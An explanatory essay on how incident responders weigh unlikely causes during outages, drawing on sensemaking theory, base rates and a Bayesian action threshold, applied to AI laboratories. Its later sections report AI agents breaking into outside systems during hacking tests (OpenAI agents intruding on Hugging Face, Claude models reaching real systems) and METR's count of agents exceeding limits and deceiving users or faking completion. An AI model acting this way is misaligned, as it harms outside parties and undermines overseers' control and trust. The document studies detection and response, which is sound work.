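# How incident responders weigh unlikely causes in the first hours of an unprecedented outage, and what this means for AI laboratories

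## What happens in the first hours of an outage

Incident response is the work of restoring a failing computer system and finding out why it failed. An outage is a period when a service is unavailable or badly degraded, and responders are the people who diagnose and end it. People who investigate a suspected break-in are also called responders, though every service may still be running. In both cases, responders start with a few signals and usually have to act before they know the cause.

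Much of the written guidance comes from companies that run large online services, especially Google, and from standards bodies. It describes how responders should work, so it is better evidence of what organizations intend than of what tired people do during an outage.

### Who responds, and what they can see

The first responder is usually the on-call engineer. If the problem is too big for one person, someone becomes incident commander. In *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of Google's reliability handbook, the commander keeps track of the overall situation and assigns the work. Other people make changes to the system, keep everyone informed, and plan for handoffs, bug reports and dinner. Google adapted this scheme from one that fire and rescue services use. The chapter's test for declaring an incident is deliberately loose: a second team has to help, customers can see the problem, or an hour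 of concentrated analysis has not solved it.

Suspected break-ins go to a security team. Reliability teams each look after particular services, but de Vesine and Randazzo told a 2026 engineering conference in *How security incidents are different... and how they're exactly the same* that security responders have to follow a single intruder from the sales software to the source code to the production machines, and can lose the trail at a boundary between teams.

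People outside the organization often help respond. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists hired monitoring firms, cloud providers and the police among the possible responders. A provider may notice an intrusion before its customer does, because it can compare events across many customers. The contract determines whether the provider may then switch anything off. Inside the organization, the power to shut down a critical service may belong to senior leaders rather than the staff monitoring the systems.

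Responders' screens show alerts, which are automatic messages that some measurement has crossed a limit. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, advises engineers to set alerts on symptoms that users would notice and mostly to avoid alerts on the system's internal behavior, because those match real harm poorly. That is sensible, but it means responders learn almost nothing about the cause from a good alert. To find the cause, they turn to dashboards, which graph measurements over time, to logs, which record individual operations, and to the list of recent changes. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* recommends that list as a productive place to start, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, such as a new configuration or a shift in load.

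The signals responders see usually conflict. In *Dear researchers*, a 2026 appeal to academics, the reliability engineer Hochstein points out that even a healthy system produces some errors, so an error seen during an outage may be unrelated to it. No single engineer understands the whole system. In Hochstein's experience, AI diagnosis tools are sometimes right and sometimes far off, and it is hard to tell which from their output. As an example of a mistaken diagnosis, Hochstein describes an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. An engineer saw data going missing on the route from a cloud provider and announced on the status page that an outside company was at fault. The data loss was real but did not cause the outage.

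### Ending the outage and explaining it

Mitigation reduces the harm from an outage, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Diagnosis is the search for the cause. Google's troubleshooting chapter tells engineers in a major outage to ignore the instinct to diagnose first, and instead to divert traffic, drop some of it, or disable parts of the system. Pilots in an emergency similarly fly the airplane first and troubleshoot second.

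Bluesky's engineers did roughly this. A new internal service was opening so many connections at once that the machine ran out of ports, the numbered slots that connections need, and one failure set off the next. The team stopped the failures by spreading the connections over a large range of local addresses, which made enough ports available. One of the engineers called this workaround "crazy, but effective". They found the underlying fault only afterward, and then removed the workaround.

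Both jobs need the same few people. *Managing Incidents* describes a fictional on-call engineer, Mary, whose data centers fail one after another. She reads thousands of log lines, suspects a recently updated module and returns the servers to the previous release, but this does not help. By then she is too absorbed in the technical work to think about the outage as a whole or to tell anyone what she is doing, and a well-meaning colleague installs his own change, which takes down the remaining servers.

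The two jobs can also interfere with each other. A restart may wipe the memory that held the evidence, and detailed logging can further slow a system that is already slow. But they can also help each other, as when Mary's rollback served as both a mitigation and an experiment. It didn't fix the outage, which counted against the recent update as the cause. Responders under pressure can easily dismiss such a result as a failed fix and forget that it is also evidence.

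### Three kinds of cause

An ordinary fault is a failure from a familiar source, such as a software bug, a bad configuration, worn hardware, or overload. Responders usually start by undoing the most recent change. Hochstein notes that they do so on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging without time pressure. This is reasonable as long as the change is easy to undo and a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes.

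An attack is a failure or intrusion that a hostile person or group causes on purpose. A quick fix can do harm in this case because the intruder may be watching the repair, whereas a system that is merely broken "won't resist being fixed", as Google's guidance on security crises puts it. An intruder who notices the repair may go quiet and keep a hidden way back in, or may destroy whatever is within reach before leaving. The guidance therefore calls for a full investigation before any correction. Its list of common mistakes includes several things that a reliability engineer would do by reflex, such as taking machines offline before knowing the scope of the intrusion, or logging in to an affected server, which exposes the engineer's credentials.

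Security responders differ on what to put first. Randazzo, the security specialist of the two conference speakers, calls removing the intruder the highest priority, but warns that blocking one account achieves little if the intruder has created others. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between recovering quickly and watching the attacker for longer. Google makes an exception where the danger is imminent and clear. They all want responders to copy evidence before wiping anything, and to work out every route in before relying on a lockout. This takes time. In de Vesine and Randazzo's example, one stolen login reaches 20 applications, one of which opens 50 servers, so responders have 71 sets of data to go through. De Vesine says a typical outage is over in a few hours, while a security case can last for weeks.

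The third kind is the novel cause, which responders have never seen before and have no procedure for, so they have no standard first move. Nelson and colleagues concede that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation and suggest writing them for the most common ones. For a novel cause, responders are left to widen the search by calling in people who know other parts of the system and asking what else was running at the time.

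Responders also solve ordinary faults that lack the usual signs by widening the search. Google describes a case in which response times rose nearly tenfold for a customer's application on App Engine, its hosting service. More traffic or a recent change usually explains such a slowdown, but traffic had spiked only briefly, and the slowdown began on a Saturday, days after the last change to the service. Other applications on the same equipment were fine. The engineers passed the problem to App Engine's developers, who also found nothing odd at first. Then one of them noticed that another measurement had risen along with the delays.

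Google's general rule is to test the most likely causes first, while considering the risk of each test. This is surely right for most outages, but it means that responders test the explanations they consider very unlikely last. How long those explanations can safely wait depends on both how likely they are and how much harm a delay would do.

An event can have causes in more than one of the three categories. Attackers often get in through a software bug, so Google treats the most dangerous security bugs as incidents even when nobody is known to have exploited them. Fixing one kind of problem can also cause another. Google warns in its recovery guidance that rolling back an unstable release may bring back a security hole that the release had closed. A hurried security patch may also bring the service down. Randazzo mentions a slower version, in which engineers receive extra access rights during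 an outage, nobody revokes those rights, and a thief later uses them.

### An invented alert

In a hypothetical case, a firewall flags a machine at 02:40 on a Sunday. The machine is in a training cluster, a group of linked computers that a company uses to train AI models. Over eleven minutes, it has sent six gigabytes of encrypted data to an outside address it had never contacted before. No service is down and no customer has complained.

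Real alerts can contain just as little information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for security analysts, reproduces a ticket from July 2026 about an internal machine that was communicating with an unexpected outside address. The address belonged to a service that lets outsiders reach internal systems. The service has legitimate uses, but at least one hostile group is known to abuse it. The analysts wrote that they could not confirm the cause and asked whether the traffic was legitimate.

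In the hypothetical alert, too, responders should first ask whether anyone is responsible for the traffic, since a researcher may have been sending files to a partner. If nobody is, they would expect to see different things under each of the three kinds of cause.

| Kind of cause | What responders should find | First move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | A change shortly before 02:40, such as a new storage address or an edited firewall rule; the same traffic from every machine that received the change | Undo the change and see whether the traffic stops |
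| Attack | A login from an unfamiliar place, or an account active at odd hours; traces on other machines; gaps in the logs | Copy the logs and memory, trace how far the intruder got, then close every route at once |
| Novel cause | No matching change and no suspicious login; perhaps a link to something that nobody thought to check | Bring in the people who run the training jobs and compare the traffic with everything active at that hour |

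The last row is unavoidably the weakest. Responders can't draw predictions from a cause nobody has thought of, so they can only notice that the predictions in the other two rows are failing. Once someone puts the new idea into words, responders can test it like any other.

### When the cause may be an AI model

One such idea is that the model sent the data itself. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by running commands and using tools over many steps. Many agents first write out their reasoning in text called the chain of thought. Laboratories train and test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses one called ExploitGym to measure whether a model can find and exploit security holes. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards off so that the score reflects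 the model's full ability.

Autonomous AI misbehavior is harmful or forbidden action that an agent takes without a person directing it. If this caused the traffic in the invented case, responders would expect the traffic to start and stop with one run of the agent, and the agent's log to contain the commands that produced it. Blocking the outside address would do little to help them tell an agent from a human intruder, because either may look for another route.

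Such misbehavior is hard to identify because it resembles more familiar problems, and OpenAI's staff encountered several such cases within a month. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool detected a machine scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. The scanning looked like normal behavior for such a test. On July 4, an internal server that supplied software to agents went down under the volume of their activity. The failure looked like an overload, and staff found signs of a break-in on the server only when they investigated the next day.

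On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and by July 20 had found that the intruders were its own agents. The techniques alone would not have revealed this. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds the techniques familiar and only the operator's speed and autonomy new.

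The definition of "incident" adds to the confusion. De Vesine explains that security staff generally use the word to mean that a malicious actor has verifiably got into systems or data, and that using it brings in lawyers and regulators. An agent that breaks out of a test has no malicious person behind it. NIST's formal definition is broad enough to include a mere violation of security policy, but every example Nelson and colleagues give begins with an attacker.

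### Postmortems and hindsight

Outsiders learn about these hours mostly from postmortems, the written accounts that organizations produce after incidents. Google's *Postmortem Culture* expects a postmortem to cover the impact, the causes, what responders did, and how to prevent a repeat. The people who write postmortems already know how the incident ended. *The Blameless Postmortem*, from the alerting software company PagerDuty, describes the resulting hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome see it as predictable even where there was little objective basis for predicting it.

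The bias comes partly from selection. A postmortem on the invented alert would open with the six gigabytes and leave out the other warnings of that night, all harmless. The responders saw all the warnings together, and may already have settled on an explanation that made the unusual one look routine. A Bluesky engineer wrote of the April outage that the evidence had been there all along, but that it was "hard to know where to look". OpenAI likewise acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. That is probably true of the June 27 scan, but the scan may not have looked alarming that day to people who knew a hacking test was running.

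Published accounts are likely to describe ordinary faults in much more detail than break-ins. Drawing on 13 years of security work, Randazzo reports that after a break-in, lawyers mostly advise companies to disclose only what law or contract requires, and that they restrict how even internal postmortems are worded and who can read them.

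## Theories of how people make sense of an unfamiliar failure

Psychologists and organization theorists developed most theories about unfamiliar failures outside computing, by studying fire crews, chemical plants and army staffs, where people also face ambiguous problems with little time. Sensemaking is their term for the process by which people build and revise an account of what is happening. The theories matter for outages mostly because of what they imply about exotic hypotheses, which are explanations that responders rate as very unlikely because they are rare or have never been seen before. The theories differ on when such a hypothesis comes to mind and what it takes for people to accept it.

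### Recognition and frames

Experienced people often diagnose by recognition. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, described a model called recognition-primed decision making, which draws partly on the command decisions of firefighters. A commander recognizes a fire as a familiar type, and so knows which cues to watch, has a sense of what should happen next, and knows the usual course of action. The commander imagines how that action would play out and takes it if it seems to work, without comparing alternatives.

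This process has no obvious way to produce an exotic hypothesis, because people can't recognize a failure they have never seen. The commander can reach one only indirectly, when something they expected fails to happen. The dangerous case is a new kind of failure that closely resembles an old one, because responders will confidently mistake it for the old one.

Data/frame theory describes what people do when recognition is not enough. *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) proposes that people always begin from some perspective, however minimal. It calls this perspective a frame, a working account that a person uses to judge which data matter and what to expect next. *A data-frame theory of sensemaking* (Klein, Phillips and colleagues, 2007) applied the idea to tasks as different as medical diagnosis and weather forecasting, and *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues,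 2007) tested a version of it for the US Army. According to *FOCUS*, one or two early pieces of data act as anchors that call up a frame, which then guides what the person looks for and how they interpret what they find.

They distinguish six things people do with frames, and the invented alert from the training cluster can illustrate all of them. Suppose the responders begin with the idea that a researcher is sending files to a partner. The responders elaborate this frame when they look up whose jobs were running at 02:40 and fill in a name. They question it when that researcher denies sending anything. They preserve it if they decide that the researcher has forgotten, or that the list of jobs is out of date. They compare frames if they consider a stolen password and a faulty backup script as rival explanations and look for evidence that would distinguish the two. If they have no frame left,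 they seek one by piecing together fragments of cause and effect they already know. They reframe when they choose new anchors and go back for data they had discarded, such as a failed connection from the same machine a day earlier.

On this theory, people start to consider an unlikely cause when they question their frame. While they are preserving the frame, they explain away one anomaly after another and never look at them together. They begin to question it when someone stops trying to reconcile an anomaly with the frame and asks why the anomaly happened.

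Sieck and colleagues used a real episode from Kosovo to see which of 60 people would ask why something unexpected had happened. The US military had cut back the armored escort for a bus that took Serb students to college, and ridership fell from 60 or more a day to 10. The students' mothers were keeping them home, but the Americans in Kosovo took a long time to find this out because they assumed that college students decide for themselves whether to travel. Given the same facts, two of the four most expert officers and three of 13 others with field experience asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with one of 23 trainees and two of 20 civilians. The numbers are small, but experience seems to have led people to ask a better question much more often than it led them to the right answer, since only three of the 60 thought of the families.

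### How a diagnosis gets stuck

Fixation means sticking to a diagnosis after the evidence should have changed it. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods studied fixation among operators of hazardous systems and described three patterns of it in 1990.

In a pattern called "this and nothing else", operators repeat the same action or recheck the same instrument, often aware that it is not helping. During an outage, a team might restart the same server for the fourth time. Someone may already have mentioned an unlikely cause, but nobody has spent any time on it.

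In "everything but that", operators jump from one explanation to another without ever reaching the correct one. This is harder to spot because it looks like open-mindedness. More brainstorming by the same people may not help much, since none of them has thought of the correct explanation. A newcomer with different experience has a better chance of suggesting it.

Operators in the "everything is OK" state see signs of trouble but treat them as normal, so they do not look for an explanation. OpenAI's on-call staff may have been in this state when they let the June 27 test run continue. A list of unlikely causes would not help people in this state until they had a reason to think something was wrong.

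Expertise only partly protects against fixating on one explanation. In another exercise by Sieck and colleagues, about an Afghan governor who had been meeting with enemies of the United States, officers with field experience considered an average of 1.41 explanations, compared with 0.78 for trainee officers. But civilians with no military background averaged 1.15, and they were initially less confident than either group of officers that they understood the situation. The Army researchers concluded that the evidence on whether experts fixate less was mixed.

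### Acting in order to find out

These accounts treat evidence mainly as something people receive and then interpret, well or badly. Weick (1988), in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, pointed out that much of it exists only because someone acted. His main case was the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. The plant's manual had instructions for dumping leaking gas into a spare tank, but for other situations it had only the advice that "the situation will determine the appropriate action".

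Weick objected that people often do not know which action is appropriate until they have taken one and seen what happens. Their choice is between "dangerous action which produces understanding and safe inaction which produces confusion". Acting also changes what they are trying to diagnose. When a temperature gauge rises unexpectedly, an operator may tap it, call the supervisor or carry on with a tea break, and that choice partly determines what the operator faces next. Weick called this enactment. People choose their first action based on what they already believe, so the results tend to confirm the belief.

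When an action is public, irreversible and freely chosen, the beliefs behind it become particularly hard to question, because people look for a strong justification for the action and in time take that justification for granted. If someone has publicly declared a gauge broken, the last possibility they will consider in a crisis is that it is working. The Bluesky engineer who blamed an outside company on the status page had made this kind of commitment, although a status page is easy to correct.

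Weick also argued that people see the events they feel able to do something about. Specialists look for problems that need their specialty and miss the rest. The theory predicts that a team with no way to stop a misbehaving agent should be slow to suspect one, and that the team should suspect it sooner if given a way to stop it. Weick's evidence is suggestive. The Bhopal plant had few sophisticated sensors and relied on workers noticing that the vapor stung their eyes, but managers had cut the operating staff from 12 to six per shift. Anyone walking near the tank would have heard it gurgling and rumbling. However, Weick chose these details from published accounts of the disaster to illustrate the theory, so they are not a test of it.

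### Mann Gulch

An exotic hypothesis can also fail when it is correct and someone has said it aloud. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) analyzes a forest fire in which this happened.

On August 5, 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, landed at Mann Gulch in Montana and met a ranger who was already fighting the fire. They expected what they called a 10:00 fire, one that a crew can surround by ten the next morning. The men grew uneasy when the fire did not behave like one. But the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped for supper and another man was taking pictures, and each man took the others' calm as evidence that the fire could not be very serious.

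Then Dodge saw that the fire had jumped the gulch and was 200 yards ahead, coming toward them. He turned the crew uphill and told them to drop their tools. As the flames gained on them, he lit a second fire in the grass. He ordered everyone to lie down in the patch it had burned, where the main fire would have no fuel, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes, two men escaped over the ridge, and 13 died.

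Weick's explanation is that the crew had stopped working as a crew. The second in command normally walked at the back and repeated orders, but Dodge had sent him ahead to lead. The line had stretched out, the men barely knew one another, and the noise made talking almost impossible. Without their tools, they were no longer sure of their role as firefighters. Weick calls this a cosmology episode, in which people lose both their sense of what is happening and the means to rebuild it. Dodge's order to walk into a fire sounded mad, and the men couldn't ask him what he meant. The two who reached the ridge, by contrast, had stayed together.

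According to this account, whether people accept a strange idea depends on whether they know and trust the person who has it, and whether they can still talk to each other. This is plausibly also true in an outage, when an engineer from an unfamiliar team joins a crowded call with an odd theory. The theories about how one person reasons do not imply that trust and communication matter in this way.

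The evidence for this story is thinner than it appears. Weick took the facts from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, and Maclean did not start gathering documents until 1976. Dodge had died five years after the fire. A member of the official inquiry team had persuaded three witnesses, including both other survivors, to alter their testimony about the timing. Weick inferred what the dead men were thinking, which nobody can know. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a critic's blog post, raises the broader concern that an influential field has based its theories and practical advice on empirical analyses by Weick that may be wrong.

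### Whether to commit early

The theories conflict most on whether responders should settle on a frame early.

Supporters of early commitment can point out that only people with expectations can notice when one fails. Mary, the on-call engineer in Google's example, learned more from her failed rollback because she already suspected the recent update. A commenter in the forum discussion of Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* notes that Klein and colleagues put this claim in falsifiable form by predicting that people who delay forming a view will perform worse. Weick also argued in a 1988 paper that acting on a provisional account simplifies a complex task, and that stress harms performance less on simple tasks.

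The opposing argument starts from the same theory. If the frame determines which data people look for, an engineer who blames a recent release will mostly read that release's logs. Errors then build on each other. Sieck and colleagues compare this to getting lost, when a traveler with the wrong route in mind misidentifies one landmark after another. At Mann Gulch, the crew members had their frame before they landed, and they found reasons to keep it until it was too late to run.

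Much of this disagreement may be about how firmly people hold a frame. Weick's conditions for commitment suggest that people can draw expectations from a private, reversible guess without feeling much need to defend it. Responders could tell each other early what they think the cause is and what observation would rule it out, while limiting the status page to symptoms. This seems the best reading of the theories together, but nobody has shown that tired responders can treat a guess as this provisional during an outage.

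The theories also conflict over whether understanding comes before action. Weick holds that people act in order to understand. Sieck and colleagues found that experts tended to work out what was happening before proposing actions, while novices mixed the two. That result comes from 11 officers and is not statistically significant. The officers were also reading reports on paper, so they could not try something and watch what happened, as people do in the situations Weick describes.

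### The West Nile outbreak

In late August 1999, a doctor in Queens, New York, told the city's health department about patients with encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. Some also had unusual muscle weakness. Investigators suspected a mosquito-borne virus, so laboratories tested for antibodies to those viruses known in the United States. On September 3, officials announced that the disease was St. Louis encephalitis, and the city began spraying to kill mosquitoes.

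Crows had also been dying around the city. Tracey McNamara, a veterinary pathologist at the Bronx Zoo, examined dead crows and then dead birds from the zoo's own collection, and found inflammation in their brains. The St. Louis virus did not explain this, because birds that carry it usually stay healthy. Another American virus, eastern equine encephalitis, does kill birds, but it should have killed the zoo's emus, which were fine. McNamara suspected that one unidentified virus was killing both birds and people. Federal disease experts at first treated the bird deaths as a separate problem. McNamara got samples to other government laboratories, and by late September scientists had identified West Nile virus, which nobody had detected in the Western Hemisphere before. West Nile and the St. Louis virus are so closely related that antibodies to one can produce a positive test for the other. In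 all, 62 people became severely ill and seven died.

Recognition explains the first diagnosis, since a known American disease matched the symptoms, the season and the laboratory result. Weick's point about capacity also applies, because the laboratories could not find West Nile virus with tests that did not include it. The announcement and the spraying were public commitments. Officials could also easily preserve their frame despite the bird deaths, because birds die for many reasons.

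But the early diagnosis was useful in the way its defenders would expect. St. Louis encephalitis implies healthy birds, so the dead crows became evidence against it. However, the person best placed to see the contradiction worked at a zoo, outside the investigation of the human cases. If this is right, the officials' mistake had less to do with choosing a frame early than with who was in a position to challenge it.

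The mistake also cost less than it might have. Mosquitoes spread both viruses, so spraying was the right mitigation under either diagnosis.

### Explaining after the fact

The theories fit the outbreak well, but data/frame theory would have fit a different response equally well. Officials kept their diagnosis for about three weeks, which the theory describes as preserving a frame. If they had dropped it after two days, the theory would have described that as questioning the frame and reframing. Sieck and colleagues regard their six activities as enough to cover all the sensemaking they observed. This makes the scheme a good vocabulary for describing what people did. However, it cannot predict a misdiagnosis, because it does not specify how much contrary evidence it takes to move a person from preserving a frame to questioning it.

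Weick's approach has the same weakness. An online guide to research on psychological safety cautions that the sensemaking perspective in *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) explains more after the fact than it predicts. Weick conceded in 1988 that his emphasis on human action might border on hyperbole, but defended it as a way to find overlooked places where people could gain control of a crisis. That is a reasonable case for searching for causes this way, but it gives little support to any particular prediction.

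Theorists mostly study disasters, rather than the many crews who expected to control a fire by 10:00 the next morning and did. Hochstein remarks that healthy computer systems also produce errors. If most odd signs mean nothing, an engineer who dismisses one is usually right. Whether a particular dismissal was reasonable depends on how often such a sign accompanies an exotic cause and how often it accompanies an ordinary one, and case studies of disasters don't provide those numbers.

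## How often each kind of cause occurs, and when an unlikely one justifies action

Responders first need to know the base rate of each possible cause, or how often it occurs among comparable incidents, to judge how seriously to take an odd sign. Regulators, industry researchers and a few companies have published counts, but these differ widely, mostly because the publishers collect different incidents and sort them differently.

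### Faults and attacks

Telecom operators in the European Union must report serious disruptions to national regulators, who send summaries to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counted 188 incidents in 2024. The regulators attributed 113 (60%) to system failures such as software bugs and broken hardware, 35 (19%) to human error, 25 (13%) to natural events and 15 (8%) to malicious action.

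Most of the 15 attacks behind the 8% figure were physical. Seven involved cable cutting, three arson and three cable theft. An 8% chance of an attack would be worth taking seriously, but this figure is little help to an engineer investigating a strange login. From 2012 to 2024 regulators reported 1,930 incidents, 114 of them malicious. Nearly half of the malicious incidents were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. Only 2% of them, or about two in 13 years, involved someone exploiting a security hole. The real number may be higher, because regulators filed more than a quarter of the malicious incidents under "other".

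The scheme would probably also miss most quiet break-ins, such as an intruder copying data for months without interrupting anything, because regulators agreed to focus on outages. Of the 188 incidents in 2024, 178 were outages. Regulators also choose one root cause even when several things went wrong. If a storm cuts the power and a site's batteries then run out, they record the cause as a natural event.

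How often a cause occurs is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Naydenov and colleagues measured harm in lost user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the hours they went without service. Natural events made up 13% of the incidents in 2024 but 35% of the lost user hours.

ENISA also publishes figures for every sector that reports to it, including hospitals, banks and energy companies. In its data as of June 2026, malicious action was a cause of 466 of the 1,508 incidents in 2024 (31%) and 941 of the 1,954 in 2025 (48%). System failures fell from 753 to 447.

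Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, the Austrian computer emergency team, suggested in *Incident Reporting* (2026) that the jump in the share of attacks was probably related to new EU reporting rules, which member states were adopting at different times. He had noticed that voluntary reports in Austria involved malicious activity much more often than mandatory ones. If the new rules brought in more reports like the voluntary ones, the share of attacks would rise even if there were no more attacks than before. The 2025 data also include 89 near misses and 81 "cyber threats", types that do not appear in earlier years, and 473 incidents with an unknown cause. Lendl considered the published figures unfit for decision making because readers cannot separate these effects.

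The same agency's figures therefore put the base rate of attacks at either 8% or 48%. The telecom figure is better for a network that has gone down, and the broader one may be better for a suspicious event that hasn't interrupted service. Neither figure describes computing clusters that train AI models.

The Uptime Institute surveys people who run data centers about their outages. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reported that power problems caused 45% of respondents' most recent serious outages, though only 96 people answered that question. In a separate survey about all IT service outages, 23% of 403 respondents named network problems, the most common answer. When 74 respondents chose up to three common causes of their major software outages, 53% chose faulty software or firmware and only 15% chose a cyberattack or other security issue. The 15%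 may overstate hostile action, because Uptime's researchers note that security-related outages increasingly include bad configurations and disruptions that staff cause while patching.

Uptime generally treats human error as a contributor to outages rather than a root cause. Of 220 respondents, 92% said it had contributed at least slightly to their major outages. ENISA's regulators do count human error as a root cause, and they attributed 19% of telecom incidents to it. The two organizations could easily put the same botched update in different categories.

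Uptime's researchers rate the accuracy of their own surveys as fair to good and that of public reports as poor. Older research on cloud outages had to rely heavily on public reports. For example, Gunawi and colleagues based a widely cited 2016 study on news stories and published postmortems. Uptime does not yet focus on large AI training sites, and Donnellan and colleagues say the frequency and causes of failures at those sites are not well understood.

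### Causes new to the responders

Novel causes are harder to count because someone has to decide which causes are new. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) covers a year of incidents at a Microsoft email service that delivers about 150 billion messages a day. Experienced on-call engineers sorted 653 incidents by root cause, and in 163 of them (25%) the category was new.

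The quarter of incidents counted as having new causes can include familiar problems, because the categories are narrow and the researchers apparently called a category new the first time it appeared in the year's records. For example, full disks caused two incidents, and the first would have counted as new even though engineers everywhere have seen full disks. The count would also have started with an empty list, so nearly every cause in the first weeks would be new, and the share of new causes should fall as the list fills up.

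The 25% is better read as a rough measure of how often engineers had no written guide to follow. In those cases, they may lose time searching for one. A few causes were themselves new to the engineers. In one severe incident, an attacker exploited a remote administration tool to crash processes across a large group of servers, a kind of attack the team had never seen.

Base rates can also change within days. Chen and colleagues found that 94% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days. One network problem caused 22 incidents in a week. Responders should therefore give a cause they saw last week much more weight than its yearly average suggests, even if nobody had heard of it before then.

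### Misbehavior by AI agents

The most useful number for an AI laboratory would be the share of alerts like the one being investigated that turn out to be caused by an agent acting on its own. The published counts do not provide it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI models could cause catastrophes, assessed the agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR collected 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR's web page *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 18 from its own tests, 24 from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously.

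METR did not try to make these examples representative. Its staff had found more than 100 cheating solutions in their own tests and kept the most interesting ones after a quick review. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from documents that Anthropic publishes about its models, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may fill so much of the list simply because the company describes their misbehavior in more detail. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and it cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse cases. The list also leaves out tasks that agents completed without misbehaving, so the 44 examples cannot be used to calculate how often agents misbehave.

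The collection is more helpful on which kinds of misbehavior to expect. In 25 of the incidents the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone to some degree, but it never effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents given hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish them, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Responders should therefore consider an agent much more likely to have broken a rule to complete its task than to be pursuing a plan of its own.

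In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a run. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

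The overall rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million, is almost useless to a responder because Anthropic deliberately included many kinds of transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking. All four incidents happened in hacking tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. A responder needs the rate among runs in that situation, which may have been high.

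Dividing the number of incidents by the 9.2 million transcripts does not give a useful rate either. Those transcripts were matches in a search that Anthropic ran afterward, where a match could be as trivial as a web address, rather than alerts that a responder had to judge at the time. The number of incidents is also uncertain. One of the four consisted of four separate runs, so the total is four if one counts incidents and seven if one counts runs, and the reviewing model may have missed others.

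OpenAI's figures come closer because they concern alerts. IT Brief UK reported that an OpenAI monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, and no conversation outside testing reached the highest level. But many of the 1,000 were tests by OpenAI staff. Calculating a rate per alert would require removing those tests and finding out how many of the remaining alerts reflected real problems.

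METR has urged companies to record such incidents systematically (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*). That would help, but a log of confirmed incidents omits false alarms. Laboratories would need to record every alert with its eventual explanation, and keep enough information to reach one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, pointed out that AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports and therefore usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought.

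### The action threshold

Responders have to decide what to do without waiting for better statistics, much as doctors have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. In 1980 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out a way to make that decision, and their reasoning also applies to outages.

The action threshold is the probability above which acting as if a hypothesis were true is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true. If responders act and it is false, they lose C, the cost of acting needlessly. If they act and it is true, they gain B, the harm they avert minus the cost of the action. Over many similar cases, a fraction p of the actions will bring the benefit and the remaining fraction, 1 − p, will be wasted. Acting is worthwhile on average when

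p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + B)

If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50%, and responders should act on any hypothesis that is more likely than not to be true. If B is 99 times as large as C, the threshold is 1%. Responders can therefore have good reason to act on a hypothesis they think is false.

To estimate p, they can start with a base rate and adjust it for what they have observed. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

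odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence that responders would expect either way has a ratio near 1 and should hardly change their minds. OpenAI's on-call staff in effect treated the June 27 network scan as evidence of this kind.

Suppose that agents acting on their own cause one in 1,000 alerts like the invented one from the training cluster. The responders then notice that the traffic started and stopped with one run of an agent. They would expect this match in 60% of cases in which an agent had sent the data and, by coincidence, in 3% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 3, or 20. This raises the odds that an agent acted on its own from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%.

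In the same calculation with whole cases, an agent causes 100 of 100,000 such alerts, and the timing matches in 60 of those 100. The timing also matches in 2,997 of the other 99,900 alerts. The responders' alert is therefore one of 3,057 with matching times, and an agent caused 60 of those.

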